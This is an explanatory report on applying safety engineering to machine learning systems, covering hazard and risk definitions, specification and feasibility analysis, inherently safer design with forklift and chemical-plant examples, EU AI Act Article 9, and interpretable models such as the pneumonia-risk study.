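# Inherently safe design, specification and feasibility analysis for machine learning systems

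## Why safety work starts before training

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A program built this way is called a learned component when it is part of a larger system, such as the module in a car that detects pedestrians in camera images. Safety engineering is a much older field. Safety engineers look for ways a plant, vehicle or machine could hurt someone, and they change the design until society will accept the remaining danger. The two fields met when manufacturers began to put learned components into cars, aircraft, industrial robots and medical devices.

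Engineers do much of their safety work on machine learning systems during or after training, through better algorithms, testing and monitoring. Three activities come before training. Inherently safe design removes or reduces a hazard, for instance by keeping people out of the aisles where a driverless forklift runs. Specification means stating what a component must do, for which inputs and how well, precisely enough to check. Feasibility analysis tests whether developers can build a component that meets the specification, and prove that it does, with data and resources they can obtain. It takes place before full development.

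### Harm, hazard, risk and epistemic uncertainty

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them under four strategies, including inherently safe design. They argued that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes much of what engineers do easier to understand. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, applied this distinction to learned components. They defined safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty when possible outcomes are severe enough to count as harm.

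They define harm as an unwanted outcome whose severity passes some threshold, which includes failing to detect a pedestrian but not making a poor film recommendation. Society sets the threshold, though not very consistently, since the public accepts far more deaths from cars than from commercial aircraft. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) follows the international standards bodies in defining harm as physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) would add psychological harm for AI systems, partly because of the experience with social media, but would leave out systemic harms, which they think present safety methods cannot handle. The definition matters because engineers do not search for the causes of harms it excludes.

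A hazard is a potential source of harm. A forklift moving near people is a hazard, and a crushed foot is the harm.

Risk is expected harm, calculated as the probability of an event multiplied by some measure of its severity. The word has other technical meanings, but this one became standard in many disciplines after an influential 1975 study of reactor safety, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). A machine with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing one person carries a risk of 0.001 expected deaths a year, as does a plant with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing a hundred. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in that context.

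All this assumes that somebody knows the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing them because we lack knowledge that we could in principle obtain. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) contrasts a gambler at a roulette table, who knows the odds, with a person choosing between two dinner parties, who does not. He argues that almost every real engineering decision resembles the choice between dinner parties, even when people treat it as roulette to simplify the calculations.

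Hansson considers a ship that is practically unsinkable according to a probabilistic analysis. By the same analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, money that would save more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. Some decision theorists would object that the chance of a mistaken calculation is one more probability to include in the analysis. Hansson replies that a calculation can hardly correct for its own possible error. The possibility of such error matters for machine learning however that dispute is resolved, because the main safety figure available is usually an error rate from a test set, which holds only as long as the conditions of use resemble the test.

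### Training by average error

To train a model, engineers choose a family of possible functions and a loss, which is a number that grows with the gap between a prediction and the right answer. Given m examples, each pairing an input x with a correct answer y, they look for the function h that makes the average loss as small as possible:

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

In statistics, minimising a model's average loss on its training data is called empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" here means the expected loss. Safety engineers also define risk as an expected value, but of harm. An ordinary loss function measures how far a prediction is from the correct value and does not account for any injury that a wrong prediction causes.

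Suppose a forklift maker has 10,000 training images, of which 20 show a person crouching behind a pallet. Model A gets 100 images wrong, but only by harmlessly confusing one kind of crate with another. Model B gets only 50 wrong, but these include all 20 images of crouching people, which it labels as empty floor. The average error is 1% for A and 0.5% for B, so a procedure that minimises the average leads to B.

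Although this example is contrived, the tendency is general. The National Academies explain that learning methods reach a low overall error partly by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, and that this does the most damage when the mix of cases changes. They give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then installed in a hospital full of military veterans or rural patients. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards for this reason, and that components need verified accuracy throughout the operational domain, meaning the stated conditions in which the makers intend the system to work.

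Varshney and Alemzadeh add several ways a low average can mislead. The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases in use, and sometimes nobody can find out how the two differ. Even when the examples come from the right distribution, they may leave large regions of it nearly empty. In those regions the model's output depends on the biases of the chosen family of functions, with little data to correct them. The average also describes only the long run. If a clinic uses a model on forty patients, the outcomes can be much worse than the expected figure, even if the model is the best possible one.

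Engineers can use cost-sensitive learning, which weights the loss so that missing a person is penalised a thousand times more heavily than mislabelling a crate. But to choose the weights, they must first work out which mistakes injure people and how badly. Weighting also doesn't help with situations that are missing from the data. Training therefore depends on earlier decisions about both the weights and the data.

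### The usual order of work

Safety engineers make those decisions in a settled order. According to the National Academies, they begin with hazard analysis, a search for the ways the system could cause harm and for their causes. In risk assessment, they estimate the likelihood and consequences of each hazard to decide which to deal with first. They choose a measure against each one, write the measures up as safety requirements, and design and build the system to meet them. They then check that the system meets its specification (verification) and that it is the right system for its purpose (validation). Maintenance and monitoring continue for as long as the system runs, and in some industries a regulator has to certify the result.

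Engineers often draw the development part of this sequence as a V. The left arm shows the requirements, running down from the whole system to its subsystems to single components. Implementation is at the point. The right arm shows the tests, running up from single components back to the whole system, so each level of testing is opposite the requirements it checks. The V-model is meant to catch mistakes early, because errors found late cost far more to fix than errors found during requirements analysis.

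Inherently safe design, specification and feasibility analysis all belong on the left arm, and each informs the others. In the forklift case, hazard analysis identifies the danger of a moving vehicle near people. Designers can then ask whether people need to be in the aisles at all. If a fence keeps them out of most of the warehouse, detecting people matters only in the loading bay, and the specification has a much smaller operational domain to cover. The specification gives the feasibility analysts a target, such as detecting a person at a set distance and light level with no more than a set number of misses. Without a target, a trial can show little more than that a detector works fairly well.

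Feasibility analysis produces either evidence that the target is achievable or a reason to make a change, such as adding a second sensor, lowering the speed limit or lengthening a fence. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) includes both results in the safety argument. Developers must justify that the chosen learning method has the inherent potential to meet its requirements. If the evidence is too weak, their options include limiting operation to specific scenarios and refining the specification.

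The classical list has no separate step for feasibility. Engineers can often judge from physics and past designs whether a conventional controller can meet a requirement, but they usually have to try building a learned component to know whether it can. The National Academies therefore include some exploratory data collection and trial training in the requirements phase, to find out how variable the data are and roughly how accuracy grows with the number of examples.

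### Evidence from control-system failures

How much do mistakes at this stage matter? The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work, examined 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that runs machines and industrial plants. It published the analysis in 1995 and kept it unchanged in the second edition, HSE's *Out of control* (2003). HSE described twelve of the incidents at length and summarised the other 22. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade report on the second edition, lists the shares by primary cause:

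| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

In 65% of the incidents, the main fault arose in specification, design or installation, before the system went into service.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells an example of a faulty specification that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding small amounts of catalyst. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to "leave all controlled variables as they were". The system engineers who wrote this meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean the values in their software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A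 fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. The program did what its programmers intended and would have passed a test based on their reading of the requirement.

The HSE percentages are rough. The 44% figure is 15 of 34 incidents, and even if those 34 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 61%. They were not random, because they came from incidents reported to the regulator, which leaves out failures that companies dealt with quietly. Assigning one primary cause to each incident also takes judgement, and hindsight biases that judgement towards specification, because an investigator can describe almost any unguarded danger as a requirement that somebody forgot to write.

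The study also predates the use of learned components in such systems. In 2003 HSE judged that the lessons still applied despite advances in control technology since 1995, but that judgement concerned conventional electronics and software. Learned components might raise or lower the share of failures that start in specification. They have no written rules that developers can check for mistakes, so an unclear requirement can more easily go unnoticed. But their performance can also decline when conditions change, which would add to the failures that begin after commissioning. The study is decent evidence that fatal mistakes often start in specification, but it gives no estimate of how often they do in machine learning systems.

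### The objection from iterative development

Machine learning projects rarely follow the order of the V-model. A team gets some data, fits a model, looks at the errors and only then understands the task. One could argue that it is therefore pointless to ask for requirements and a feasibility verdict before training, since both come from the experiments.

Shaw has some sympathy with this. She argues that specifications in practice are incomplete and keep changing, and that it was never realistic, even for ordinary software, to treat them as static and complete. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a safety engineering proposal for automated vehicles, makes a similar complaint about the V-model, which it says encourages the belief that requirements are known inputs to development.

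The most detailed evidence comes from *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026), a fifteen-month study of one project. The system sorts citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform, which holds more than 60,000 of them. The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project documents and interviewed six of the people involved. Only 40% of the 95 had ever been formally recorded. Most of the requirements emerged from experiments, model outputs and integration work after modelling had begun. The central one was the list of categories. The team first had software group the proposals with no set vocabulary. A government taxonomy was then introduced for comparison, became the standard for judging the groups, and helped push the team towards a different kind of model, but no requirements document recorded the change.

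This is a single case, the first author worked on the team, and putting a proposal under the wrong heading injures nobody. It is good evidence that requirements do emerge late, but weaker evidence that they have to. The taxonomy emerged when the team asked for a vocabulary. Someone could have asked for one in the first month, though perhaps nobody knew to ask before seeing the first groupings. The project also ended up with no shared threshold for an acceptable result and no evaluation in use, which a safety engineer would see as consequences of letting requirements emerge late.

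Practitioners seem to regard the early phase as necessary. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues surveyed 188 of them in 25 countries for *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024). Respondents rated understanding the problem as the most relevant and most complex of seven project phases, and they named trouble with it among the common reasons projects fail outright. These are opinions rather than measurements of projects, but they come from the people who do the iterating.

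The usual reply to the objection is to include experiments in the early work. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), developers begin with a feasibility analysis, in which they audit the available data and the quality of its labels and test a simple baseline model before committing to a level of performance. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) keeps an early specification but lets the team revise it as they learn more.

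Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI*, turn the V-model into a loop. Engineers define the operational domain for the whole system, narrow it to the function in question, and translate the result into requirements on the data. They record these requirements separately from the dataset so that, if monitoring later reveals a failure, they can tell whether the definition was wrong or the dataset failed to cover it. In either case, they start the next round with the operational domain. The National Academies consider such an outer loop unavoidable for any system that will encounter new kinds of objects, such as a car on public roads.

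The safety engineer Philip Koopman, as Shaw reports, argues that machine learning breaks the V-model because the V-model relies on rigorous checks at each level and machine learning is probabilistic. Repeating the cycle does not resolve this objection, since the component remains probabilistic. Engineers can make the requirement checkable by writing it as a maximum error rate for each scenario, but the check is statistical and only as reliable as the test cases are representative of the scenario.

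If early work includes training trial models, then "before training" can only mean before training the model that will be deployed, and a careless team could call any model a trial. The order still matters, because some parts of a specification depend less on experiments than others. A team knows that a forklift can crush a person before it collects any images, and the number of such accidents that society will tolerate doesn't depend on what a network can learn. Only a trial, however, will reveal the miss rate that a detector can reach. A team that waits for the trial before deciding what miss rate is acceptable will be tempted to accept whatever it got. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* instead has engineers change what they want the function to do when a requirement proves infeasible. For example, a car that cannot detect pedestrians well enough in the dark would no longer drive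 at night.

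## Inherently safe design as the removal of a hazard

Inherently safe design began as an idea about chemical plants. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, drew a general lesson from the 1974 explosion that wrecked a chemical works at Flixborough, England. He presented it in a 1977 lecture, published the next year as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to the engineering magazine CEP (2012), Kletz urged companies to eliminate hazards where possible rather than rely on safety systems and procedures to manage them. His own definition of inherently safe design, which appears in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, contrasts avoiding a hazard with adding protective equipment to control it.

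The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, shows how large the difference can be. A pesticide plant there leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, and killed thousands of people. The plant made the chemical in one step, used it up in a later one, and kept a large stock in between. An episode of Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* on Kletz's work calls this stock convenient but nonessential. If the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank, even if every alarm and operator had failed.

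Engineers now group such changes under four techniques. Minimising means keeping less of a dangerous substance, as the Bhopal plant could have done. Substituting means using something less dangerous, such as water and detergent in place of a flammable solvent. Moderating means using the dangerous substance in a milder form, for instance diluted, or as a cold liquid instead of a pressurised gas. Simplifying means designing a problem out so that nobody has to add equipment to deal with it, as with plugs that fit together only the right way.

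Engineers usually prefer the phrase "inherently safer" to "inherently safe". *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), says it may be impossible to make a refinery inherently safe, because fuels burn. Customers buy fuel to burn it, and a forklift has to move to be useful. Designers can often reduce such hazards, but they can't remove them without giving up the function.

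### The other three strategies

Besides inherently safe design, Möller and Hansson list safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh use an airship to show how inherently safe design differs from the other strategies. Designers can fill the airship with hydrogen and add apparatus to stop the gas igniting, or they can remove the hazard of a gas fire by using helium, which doesn't burn. The table gives an ordinary example of each strategy and the counterpart that Varshney and Alemzadeh propose for machine learning.

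| Strategy | Ordinary engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Helium instead of hydrogen | Models people can read; inputs that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A bridge that can bear twice its maximum load | Training for the worst plausible conditions of use |
| Safe fail | A handle that stops the train if the driver lets go | A model that declines to answer and refers the case to a person |
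| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Careful user interfaces, open data |

Safety reserves have a mathematical form in training. Let θ stand for something developers don't know about the conditions of use, such as how often each kind of object will appear. R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under θ, and R*(θ) is the expected loss of the best model for those conditions. Developers then choose h to make the largest value of this ratio, over all plausible θ, as small as possible:

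R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

If the largest value is 1.5, the model's expected loss is at most 50% above the best achievable, whichever of those conditions holds. This guarantee is useful, but it does not remove the hazard, and even the best achievable loss may include serious accidents.

Designers should prefer removing a hazard to controlling it because removal reduces epistemic uncertainty as well as risk. Hansson gives the example of fireproof materials, which engineers consider better than flammable materials kept at a low temperature. Temperature control can fail, and the estimate of how often it fails can also be wrong. Helium does not burn, so the designers of a helium airship don't need to estimate how often sparks occur.

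Adding safeguards helps less when they tend to fail together. Nuclear engineers assume that their barriers fail independently because the barriers work on different physical principles, and they use this assumption to calculate very low accident probabilities. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, warns that the assumption no longer holds when software replaces physical devices. Suppose a forklift's person detector and its backup monitor each miss one person in 100. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same person one time in 10,000. If both use the same camera and most misses happen in glare, both could miss the same person close to one time in 100.

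A fence around the forklift's aisles is a borderline case of inherently safe design. System safety notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish passive safeguards, which protect people just by being there, from active ones, which must detect a danger and respond. A fence is passive, so it doesn't depend on a detector, but somebody can still leave the gate open. It would be better to lay out the warehouse so that nobody has work to do in the aisles. ISO (2003) counts such choices about how people and machines interact as inherently safe design, even though the moving forklift remains. The category therefore covers keeping people away from a hazard as well as removing it, as long as the layout of the work keeps them away rather than an added barrier.

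### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a component does what its specification requires. Making a component more reliable can make the system more dangerous. In Leveson's example, raising a pressure tank's burst pressure relative to its working pressure makes ruptures less frequent, but a rupture may now bring an explosion or a chemical reaction. The textbook chapter *Safety*, which applies the example to machine learning, explains that thicker walls hold until the pressure is higher, so the eventual explosion is more violent. The chapter recommends a relief valve, which makes the tank safer even with thinner, less reliable walls. The valve is a safe-fail measure, whereas an inherently safer tank would hold less gas or hold it at lower pressure.

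Accidents also happen when every component is reliable. Leveson notes that no component failed in the chemical reactor overheating described earlier as a failure of specification. A sensor correctly reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer froze the controls as required. By chance, this happened just as the flow of cooling water was beginning to increase. Reliability analysts could have tried to calculate the probability of this coincidence, but Leveson points out that engineers who knew of the scenario would simply have required the water valve to open before the catalyst valve.

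Such a change is much cheaper to make on paper than in a finished plant. Leveson cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 90% of the design decisions affecting safety in the concept and requirements phases. The estimate comes from a 1980 book and is not specific to learned components. The reasoning behind it still applies to them, since a warehouse operator who has already bought fast forklifts and built mixed aisles will find it easier to buy a better detector than to redesign the warehouse.

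### The four techniques in a learned system

Designers can minimise the hazard in the warehouse by reducing the moving vehicle's kinetic energy. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a loaded forklift weighing 3,000 kg carries 6,000 joules at two metres per second and 1,500 at one. Halving the speed also cuts its braking distance to a quarter. Even if the detector makes the same mistakes, each one is likely to do less damage.

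Designers can replace a learned component with a written rule. For example, if a learned planner chooses the forklift's path through the warehouse, a rule that keeps the forklift on fixed, marked routes could replace it. Workers would then know where the forklift goes, and engineers could check the rule by reading it. The forklift would be less flexible, however, because it would have to wait when a pallet blocked its route.

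A hospital can moderate a dosing model by having it recommend doses instead of setting an infusion pump directly. A wrong dose then reaches the patient only if a doctor accepts it.

One way to simplify a system is to narrow its function. If pallets only travel between floor-level bays, the vehicle needs no lifting mast. Without a mast, no load can fall from a height, and no model has to detect whether a high shelf is clear.

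How designers carry out a change matters as much as which technique it belongs to. A motor that cannot drive the forklift faster than one metre per second limits the forklift's energy by design, whereas a software speed limit on a powerful motor is a safeguard, since a bug or a changed setting can lift it. Advice is weaker still, because its effect depends on the person who receives it.

### Accuracy, abstention and added checks

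A more accurate model can make a system safer without making it inherently safer. Suppose engineers cut the detector's misses from one person in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If nothing else changes, missed detections will cause about a tenth as many collisions, so the system is safer by Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition. But the forklift still hits a missed person just as hard, and the improvement depends on an error rate that may not hold in new conditions. A warehouse manager who trusts the better detector might also raise the speed limit, much as Hansson notes that drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later.

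The same reasoning applies to robustness, which is the ability to keep a prediction unchanged under small changes to the input, such as blur or rain on the lens. *Safety* treats both accuracy and robustness as matters of reliability. Both are still important, because when a hazard has to remain, the detector's miss rate may determine how many people get hurt.

A model that abstains when it is unsure is an example of safe fail. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe the usual method, in which the model declines to answer when an input lies close to the boundary between two classes, and a person decides instead. This is reasonable in regions with many training examples, but where there are few or none, an input can lie far from the boundary and still get a confident wrong answer. They recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a person. When a decision has to be made within milliseconds,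 a person can't step in, and the system can only stop. Stopping suits a forklift or a nuclear reactor, but as Leveson observes, an aircraft in flight can't always shut its systems down.

Checks on a model's output don't remove hazards either. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for robots that take commands through a language model. The language model first lists the hazards in a command. Fixed rules then accept the command, reject it or ask for missing information, and a monitor checks the robot against safety conditions while it works. In tests that included 230 written commands, the gate greatly reduced the number of defective commands accepted but still accepted most harmless ones.

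One example command tells the robot to bring hot coffee to the user's daughter. The gate might request her age. Its decision depends on a language model identifying the risk of burns and on a library of safety conditions that people wrote in advance. Serving the coffee lukewarm would remove the scalding hazard, whatever the gate decided. The gate's advantage is that it can cover many different tasks, since nobody can redesign every object in a home.

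### Substitutes that bring new hazards

Chemical companies have learned to be careful with substitutes. Manufacturers of brake cleaner replaced the solvent dichloromethane with n-hexane for environmental reasons, but n-hexane later proved toxic to nerves. A substitute for acrylamide was safer for users, but making it required highly toxic hydrogen cyanide, so the danger moved to the factory. Substitutes can also look safe just because few people have studied them.

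The techniques can also conflict with each other. According to Chemical Processing's *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety*, a plant that keeps less of a chemical on site may have to run at higher pressure or temperature. In the warehouse, halving the speed of the forklifts could mean buying nearly twice as many to move the same goods. People would meet forklifts more often, although each collision would carry a quarter of the energy. The change is probably worthwhile if severe injuries become much rarer at low speed, but the designers have to count the extra encounters before concluding that it is.

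Replacing automatic action with human oversight can create a new hazard too. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people make poor backups for automation because they grow complacent and lose track of what is happening when they are not actively in control. They cite the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car on automated driving failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues argue that the driver bore the blame for the failure of a larger system.

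This is a stronger objection to human backups than to advice. The safety driver had little to do for long stretches, while a doctor who must set every dose stays involved. But a doctor who sees hundreds of good recommendations may stop checking them. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 principle of machine design that suggests a remedy: if an operator's act is essential to safety, the machine should not run until the operator has done it. A dosing tool could require the doctor to enter a dose before it shows the model's recommendation. That would take more of the doctor's time, and hospitals would have to test whether doctors worked out the dose or just typed in a number.

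### Whether a model can be inherently safe

*Safety* argues that only systems can be safe or unsafe. Software harms people by controlling something physical or by giving them information they act on. The chapter's example is a delivery robot that goes too fast along a pavement without recognising pedestrians. The cause could be a mistaken detection, a wrong choice of speed, a bug in the speed controller or faulty brakes. An engineer who examined only the detector would miss most of these causes and could not tell how badly a collision would hurt someone. The same detector might be harmless in an app that sorts holiday photographs. Leveson likewise treats safety as a property that arises when components work together.

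Varshney and Alemzadeh think designers can build inherent safety into a model. A complex model may learn a quirk of its training data that leads to harm when conditions change. If people can interpret the model, they can find the quirk and exclude it. Designers can also leave out inputs that have no causal connection to the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that these steps may lower accuracy on standard tests, but expect them to reduce epistemic uncertainty. Other ways to change the model itself include placing hard constraints on its outputs and filtering dangerous material from its training data.

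The systems view is right about claims of complete safety, since nobody can establish that a forklift is safe by examining only its detector. But taken strictly, the argument would also rule out many standard examples of inherently safe design. A fireproof panel is a component too, and whether a fire hurts anyone depends on the whole building. Engineers still call the panel inherently safer because they mean safer with respect to one hazard, fire, and the panel removes fuel for a fire in any building.

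It seems reasonable to call a model inherently safe when its designers name the hazard and the system from which it has been removed. They could claim, for example, that a medical model with no access to the hospital's name cannot base a diagnosis on it directly. They would still have to check whether other inputs, such as the style of the images, reveal the hospital. Such a claim is narrower than "the model is safe", and other people can check it. Its weakness is that someone must recognise which patterns are dangerous, whereas the makers of a fireproof panel already know that fire is the hazard.

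### The order of measures in standards and law

Machine designers already have to consider hazard removal first if they follow ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety. Keyence's *3-step Method*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, gives its order of priority:

1. Inherently safe design measures.
2. Safeguarding and complementary protective measures.
3. Information for use, such as warnings and instructions.

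ISO gave its reasons in the 2003 edition of an earlier part of the standard. Measures built into the machine are likely to remain effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards may fail, people may bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. The 2010 edition has not yet been replaced. BSI published a third draft of its successor, *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), on 20 July.

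EU machinery law sets the same order. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, a manufacturer breaks the rules if it only mentions a hazard in the operating instructions when an economically feasible design change could eliminate it.

The EU's AI Act applies a similar order of priority to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 9*, on risk management, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through adequate design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. They must also give the organisations that use the system the required information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable.

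The wording is looser than in ISO 12100. A provider who trains a more accurate model has arguably reduced a risk through development, and so might satisfy the design requirement while leaving the hazard in place. A designer following ISO 12100 has to ask whether the dangerous movement is necessary. Lawmakers also softened the provision before adopting it. An earlier version would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. "Technically feasible" is still a demanding standard because it doesn't mention cost, but regulators and courts have yet to show how strictly they will read it.

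Article 9 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, which, according to the National Law Review, include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

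Driverless forklifts will be regulated differently, because the same amendment moved machinery out of the direct scope of Article 9. It also requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this should spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment while keeping the requirements for high-risk AI.

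### Neglect of design in AI research

In July 2026 Kroll and colleagues argued that AI researchers pay too little attention to inherently safe structures. They describe three main directions in AI safety work: making components more reliable, demanding better performance from them, and carrying out audits and documentation without showing how these lead to safe outcomes. They also object to developers delegating safety to filters and guard models, and would rather designers arranged systems so that the points of hazard don't exist.

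The argument fits the standard order of measures, and the examples in this section show why it matters. Machine learning teams naturally start with better detectors and output checks, but neither reduces the energy of a forklift. There is little evidence, though, for the claim as a description of the research field. Kroll and colleagues drew their lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and did not count papers or compare spending on different approaches. Disasters show how organisations fail, but not how often projects with the same faults avoid an accident. Published research may also understate the amount of design-level work, because an engineer who chooses a weaker motor or moves a walkway has little reason to write a paper about it.

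Varshney and Alemzadeh would also classify research on readable models as work on inherently safe design, but Kroll and colleagues list interpretability among the approaches that shift the job of noticing and controlling risk to operators and users. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on whether a model can be inherently safe.

Design-level work may be rare partly because of how companies divide the work between them. A company that trains a general-purpose model often doesn't know whether a customer will use it in a photo app or a vehicle. It can change the model, but not a vehicle's speed or a warehouse's layout. The customer controls both, but may assume that the developer has already dealt with safety.

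## Interpretable models and causal features as safe design choices

A developer who controls only the model, and not the vehicle or warehouse where it operates, can still choose what kind of model to train and which inputs to give it. Varshney (2016) argued in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that these choices can remove a hazard and so count as inherently safe design. The hazard is a pattern in the training data that causes the model to make errors once it is in use.

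### Varshney's argument

The argument, which Varshney and Alemzadeh later restated, has five steps:

1. Training data may contain unknown quirks that will be absent when the model is in use.
2. Complex models, such as deep neural networks, can exploit these quirks, and it is very hard to tell how they will behave without them.
3. People can find a quirk in a readable model and take it out.
4. If designers leave out every input that does not cause the outcome, the quirks go with those inputs.
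5. Either choice makes the model safer by reducing epistemic uncertainty, even if it costs some accuracy on standard tests.

Suppose every person in the forklift maker's training images wears an orange vest. A neural network might learn to detect orange instead of people. It would do well on test images from the same warehouse but miss a visitor in a grey coat. Engineers who could read the network's rule would see the mistake and correct it. Withholding the hospital's name from a medical model is an example of the fourth step.

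Minimising average loss does not by itself lead to readable rules or causal inputs, so Varshney would restrict training to functions that have these properties. He recommends this only for uses such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where mistakes do serious harm and the training data may not match the cases in use. He thinks average accuracy is enough for choosing the top news story on a web page.

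Few engineers would dispute the first two steps, but the other three depend on claims about accuracy, human readers and causes, all of which researchers have since tested.

### Explanations added afterwards

Developers often train a complex model and then use a second method to explain it, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the output. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count this as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. An engineer can therefore find nothing wrong with the explanation and still miss a fault in the model.

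*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how several common interpretability methods fall short. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, can show that some information is present there, but not that the model uses it. Highlighting methods often measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, which may differ from how it responds to changes that matter to people. A language model's written reasoning can be plausible even if it had little to do with the answer.

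An imperfect explanation can still reveal a hazard. If it always highlights the vest, the forklift engineers have good reason to collect images of people without vests. A normal-looking explanation is much weaker evidence that there is no hazard, because the detector may depend on something the method missed.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known example in favor of readable models comes from an American project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Home treatment saves money and is safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

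Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor.

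A less accurate program, which learned written rules, learned the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked doctors about it, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner. They got such fast and aggressive treatment that they died less often than other patients.

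The rule was therefore true of patients who had received this treatment. But the predictions were meant to be used to decide who would receive it. If a model had rated asthma patients as low risk, they might have been sent home, where their risk would have been well above average.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

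Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They used a more flexible kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each of the 46 inputs and a small map for each of ten pairs of inputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + (ten terms for pairs)

Experts can examine each curve separately. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of −2.2, which is close to the average, means a probability of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to that score, which raises the probability to at least 23%.

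The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raised the score. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason, and nobody in the original project had recognised these patterns. The curve for heart rate was suspiciously flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The data contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because normal rates had been entered as zero.

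More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the asthma problem. As Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk, patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so a model scored better if it learned the pattern. However, an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the pattern.

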